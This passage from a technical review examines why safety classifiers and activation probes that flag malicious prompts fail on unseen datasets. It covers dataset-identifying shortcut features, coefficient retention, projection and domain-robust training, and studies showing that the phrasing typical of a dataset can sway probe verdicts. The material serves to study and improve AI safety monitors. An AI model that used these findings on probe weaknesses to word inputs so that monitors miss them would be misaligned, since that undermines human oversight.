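Image researchers have known about this problem for longer. Sun and colleagues trace it to 2011, when Torralba and Efros introduced the game "Name That Dataset" to expose bias in image collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) found that neural networks were still surprisingly good at the game. Their accuracy on new images rose with the number of training images, which suggests they had learned general patterns and not just memorised pictures. For text, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a small language model could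 tell which of six sources a passage came from with 98.25% accuracy. One source was computer code and another was Wikipedia, which made the task easier.

Datasets differ in topic as well as layout, so high accuracy at identifying a prompt's source dataset doesn't show that formatting reveals the source. It also doesn't show that a safety classifier uses the source. A cue can also mislead a classifier without identifying a source. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guard models, which screen prompts and responses, treat refusal wording as a sign of harmlessness, in line with their training labels.

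### Holding out whole datasets

The main classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* is a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, where every source appears in both training and testing, but 0.912 when whole sources were held out, a gap of 8.4 points. Across the four language models in the study, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

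The loss on individual datasets varied widely around the average. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without that dataset in training. Leaving a dataset out lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one case and 25.4 in another. On Enron, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the share of ordinary e-mails wrongly flagged rose from under 1% to more than one in six. One possible reason is that the pool also contains malicious e-mails. Without Enron, these are the clearest examples of e-mail layout in the training data, so the classifier may have learned to associate that layout with malicious prompts instead of harmless ones.

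Accuracy barely fell on Dolly and OpenOrca, two collections of harmless instructions. When each was held out of training, the classifier still labeled 99.6% and 98.0% of their prompts correctly, respectively, presumably because the other collection, which is similar, stayed in the training data. Holding out a source is an easier test when similar sources remain in training, which Fomin lists among the method's limitations.

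The pooled AUC of 0.912 compares scores from 17 classifiers, one for each held-out dataset. If one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each ranks its own prompts well. This seems to have happened to some extent, since the best decision threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But these differences between classifiers can't fully explain the pooled AUC, because the AUC also ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 within single mixed datasets, each scored by one classifier.

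The problem persisted with a larger pool of datasets. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 datasets and five kinds of probe. The AUC was 0.998 in cross-validation and between 0.81 and 0.92 with whole datasets held out, and it varied a lot with the choice of dataset. This replication is not independent because it comes from the same company.

### Does the wording of a dataset trigger the probe?

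Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset, so a prompt's source always determined its label. The probes were more than 98% accurate on ordinary test prompts. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of data, so the labels were easy to predict from wording alone.

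On datasets they had not been trained on, the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in a harmless dataset, but only 0% to 43% in two malicious ones. A probe that labeled nearly all unfamiliar prompts harmless would produce this pattern. The probes therefore failed on the new data, but we can't tell from these accuracies whether they ranked the new prompts badly or just had the wrong threshold.

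Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased cleaned prompts from two of the datasets, changing the phrasing but not the meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

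So the phrasing typical of a malicious dataset was often enough to make the probes flag an innocent prompt. Content mattered too, since the probes flagged at least 98% of the original prompts and fewer of the cleaned ones. The experiment tested harmful prompts in their original phrasing and innocent prompts in both that phrasing and GPT-4o's paraphrase. It did not test harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased in the same way. If the probes also called those harmless, they would be responding to little except phrasing.

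### Testing on new sources as routine

Some developers of safety classifiers test on sources outside the training data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of such classifiers, trained on 18 datasets and kept nine others only for testing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) deliberately makes every test set differ from the training data. For instance, one set of harmless prompts that might cause false alarms has no coding questions in its validation part and only coding questions in its test part.

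*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a commercial detector that undergoes a held-out-source test and about a dozen other checks before each release. The other checks vary in value. One shuffles the labels after the detector has made its predictions and confirms that the predictions match the shuffled labels only by chance. Any detector would pass this check, even one that relied entirely on a prompt's source, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the predictions.

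### How coefficient retention works

A held-out-source test shows that a classifier does worse on new sources but gives no hint of which features are responsible. Fomin therefore compared the weights of classifiers trained with and without each dataset. Let *wⱼ* be the weight of feature *j* in a classifier trained on the whole pool, and let *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

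$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

The minimum shows which dataset the feature depends on most. In this invented example, positive weights count towards "malicious" and negative weights towards "harmless".

| Feature | Whole pool | Without Enron | Without dataset B | Without dataset C | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E-mail signature | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.10 |
| Intent to cause harm | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
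| Stock opening | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.25 |

The weight on the e-mail signature falls by nine-tenths when Enron is left out, so nearly all of it came from that corpus. The weight on the stock opening changes sign without dataset B, so in the other datasets the opening is weakly associated with the opposite class.

Fomin computed retention for the 50 most important sparse autoencoder features and called a feature a shortcut if it kept less than half its weight. On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 features (28%) met this definition, and on a second model 44% did.

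These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, a cut-off that requires features to keep 30% of their weight flags 14% of them, and a 70% cut-off flags 56%. The share also rises with the number of features examined, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. Fomin calls the 50% cut-off a conservative middle ground, but the method gives no reason to prefer it, so the 28% figure is better used for comparison than as a measurement of how many features are shortcuts.

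A feature with low retention may still be a legitimate part of what "malicious" means rather than a shortcut. If one dataset supplied nearly all the examples of some kind of harm, a feature that correctly detected that harm would lose much of its weight when the dataset was removed. A feature can also lose weight to another that is almost always active at the same time, with little change in the regression's predictions.

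### Two kinds of dataset-dependent feature

Fomin divides the flagged features into two kinds. A *pure shortcut* identifies a dataset directly, as an e-mail signature does. A *context-dependent shortcut* is active in several datasets, but its link to the label depends on which of them are in the pool. Suppose a feature appears to predict malice because 900 of the 1,000 prompts in which it is active are malicious. If 800 of those malicious prompts came from a single dataset, removing that dataset leaves the feature active in 100 malicious prompts and 100 harmless ones, so it no longer helps to tell them apart.

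To separate the two kinds, Fomin used the *firing ratio*, the share of malicious prompts that activate a feature divided by the share of harmless prompts that do.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retention below 50% | 8 (pure shortcuts) | 6 (context-dependent shortcuts) |
| Retention 50% or more | 13 | 23 |

The six context-dependent features are more troublesome for a developer, because they separate the classes well in the pooled data and a simple count would give no reason to suspect them. One kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was missing.

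This division is even less stable than the overall share. With a firing-ratio cut-off of 1.0, 11 of the 14 flagged features count as context-dependent, and with a cut-off of 2.0 only one does. Taken literally, the ratio also misclassifies cues for harmlessness. A signature that appears in 40% of harmless prompts and 1% of malicious ones separates the classes well, but its ratio of 0.025 puts it in the column that Fomin describes as weak class separation.

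Fomin uses retention to try to improve explanations of single predictions. The method multiplies each feature's usual contribution, activation times weight, by its retention. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved up had an average retention of 0.990, compared with 0.265 for those that moved down. Multiplying by retention almost guarantees such a difference, so the difference is weak evidence that the new explanations are better.

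### Removing the flagged features changed almost nothing

If these features caused the failures on new datasets, removing them should help. Fomin set all 14 to zero and repeated the held-out-source test. The average AUC went from 0.867 to 0.866. One dataset improved by 2.8 points and another got worse by 2.4, while the dataset with the highest AUC stayed at 0.990.

Fomin accepts that the analysis identifies features that depend on particular datasets but doesn't explain the gap between cross-validation and the held-out-source test. A comparison of two reading positions supports this. Taking features from the last token of the whole prompt template, instead of the last token of the user's message, produced a larger share of flagged features (46% against 30%) but a higher AUC (0.904 against 0.867). If the flagged features caused most of the loss in performance, we would expect the position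 with more of them to have the lower AUC.

Removing the features probably had so little effect because they were redundant. Suppose 20 features respond to Enron's layout, and each adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a prompt is harmless. Together they add 10, which alone gives a probability of 99.995%. Deleting five of them leaves 7.5, or 99.94%, and no decision changes. The autoencoder has 131,072 features and Fomin examined only the top 50, so many others could have substituted for the ones removed. Redundancy also makes occlusion fail when a header and a footer are each enough to determine the classification.

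The negative result comes from an average over only the six mixed datasets, because computing an AUC within a dataset requires prompts of both classes. This leaves out the 11 sources where recognising the dataset is enough to know the label. The feature-based classifier was also weaker than the one using raw activations (pooled held-out AUC of 0.838 against 0.912), and Fomin did not repeat the analysis on raw activations. Source cues could therefore still explain part of the main gap, but nobody has shown that they do.

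### Why source and safety are hard to separate

Projection removes source information more thoroughly than deleting a list of features. Let *μᵢ* be the average activation for source *i*. The differences between these averages span a small subspace, with at most 16 dimensions for 17 sources, out of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the projected activation is

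$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h.$$

After this step every source has the same average activation, so no linear classifier can give one source a higher average score than another. This helps with redundant formatting cues because it removes all their effects on the averages at once.

Projecting out the differences between source averages also removes information about harm. If one source has only malicious prompts and another has only harmless ones, their averages differ partly because of layout and partly because one set of prompts is harmful. The projection removes the whole difference. Any linear classifier will then give the two sources the same average score, when a safety classifier should score the malicious source higher.

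In a source with both malicious and harmless prompts, the projection keeps only the part of the difference between them that lies outside the removed subspace. If the part inside the subspace has 0.8 times the length of the full difference, the part that remains has √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times that length. The projection therefore removes more of the safety signal the more that signal overlaps with the source signal, and single-class datasets guarantee some overlap.

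Fomin also tried two training methods designed to make classifiers work across groups of data. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second classifier to predict each example's source from the main network's internal representation, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. Accuracy rose by 13 points on one dataset, fell by 9 on another, and varied with the random seed. Fomin regards the gap as an open problem.

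The structure of the pool limits both Group DRO and DANN. Group DRO needs at least one group with noticeable error, but a classifier that recognises the sources can do well on almost all of them in training. DANN has the same problem as projection, because removing information about whether a prompt came from Enron or from an entirely malicious dataset also removes information about its label.

### Choosing better data

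Adding the right dataset to the pool might help more than changing the training method. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, tried to predict which one to add. In each of 50 trials, they started with ten datasets, chose another as the target, and ranked six candidates by how much each would improve accuracy on it. To compare datasets, they measured how the model's activations changed when they placed a question before each prompt, such as whether the prompt was malicious.

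LeVi and colleagues' best combination of three measures picked the right candidate in 18 of 19 trials (94.7%), compared with one in six for guessing. They chose and scored that combination on the same trials, and they warn that the figure may be optimistic. Eight ways of reading the activations and eight measures of similarity give 64 single predictors and 41,664 groups of three. If each group were independent and right half the time, one or two would get at least 18 out of 19 by luck. Over all 50 trials, the best pair was right 62% of the time, and the best single predictor, which used ordinary activations without the added question, 52%.

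Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, avoid the problem when they build the data. They found that on some public safety datasets a probe came close to its best score after only 32 labelled examples, and that on many of them the label could be predicted from the words alone. So they built six datasets from *minimal pairs*, two texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. In the simplest dataset, one text has Bruce Darnell serving in the United States Army, which is true, and the other has him serving in the Marine Corps, which is false. The false answers are true of other people, so the name of an organisation doesn't reveal the label.

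In the two datasets closest to Fomin's, each harmful request and its harmless counterpart appear in the same surrounding text. Every source, layout and stock phrase in that text is therefore equally common in both classes, so a classifier can't use it to predict the label. Claude wrote the requests and their counterparts, and Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing in only one class so that later pairs could use them in the other.

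These tasks are much harder to solve from a few examples. On the true and false statements, probes trained on 32 labels did little better than chance at every model size. With a million labels, the more elaborate probe reached an AUC of 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.944 on the largest. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so these scores don't measure how well the probes would work on prompts from other sources.
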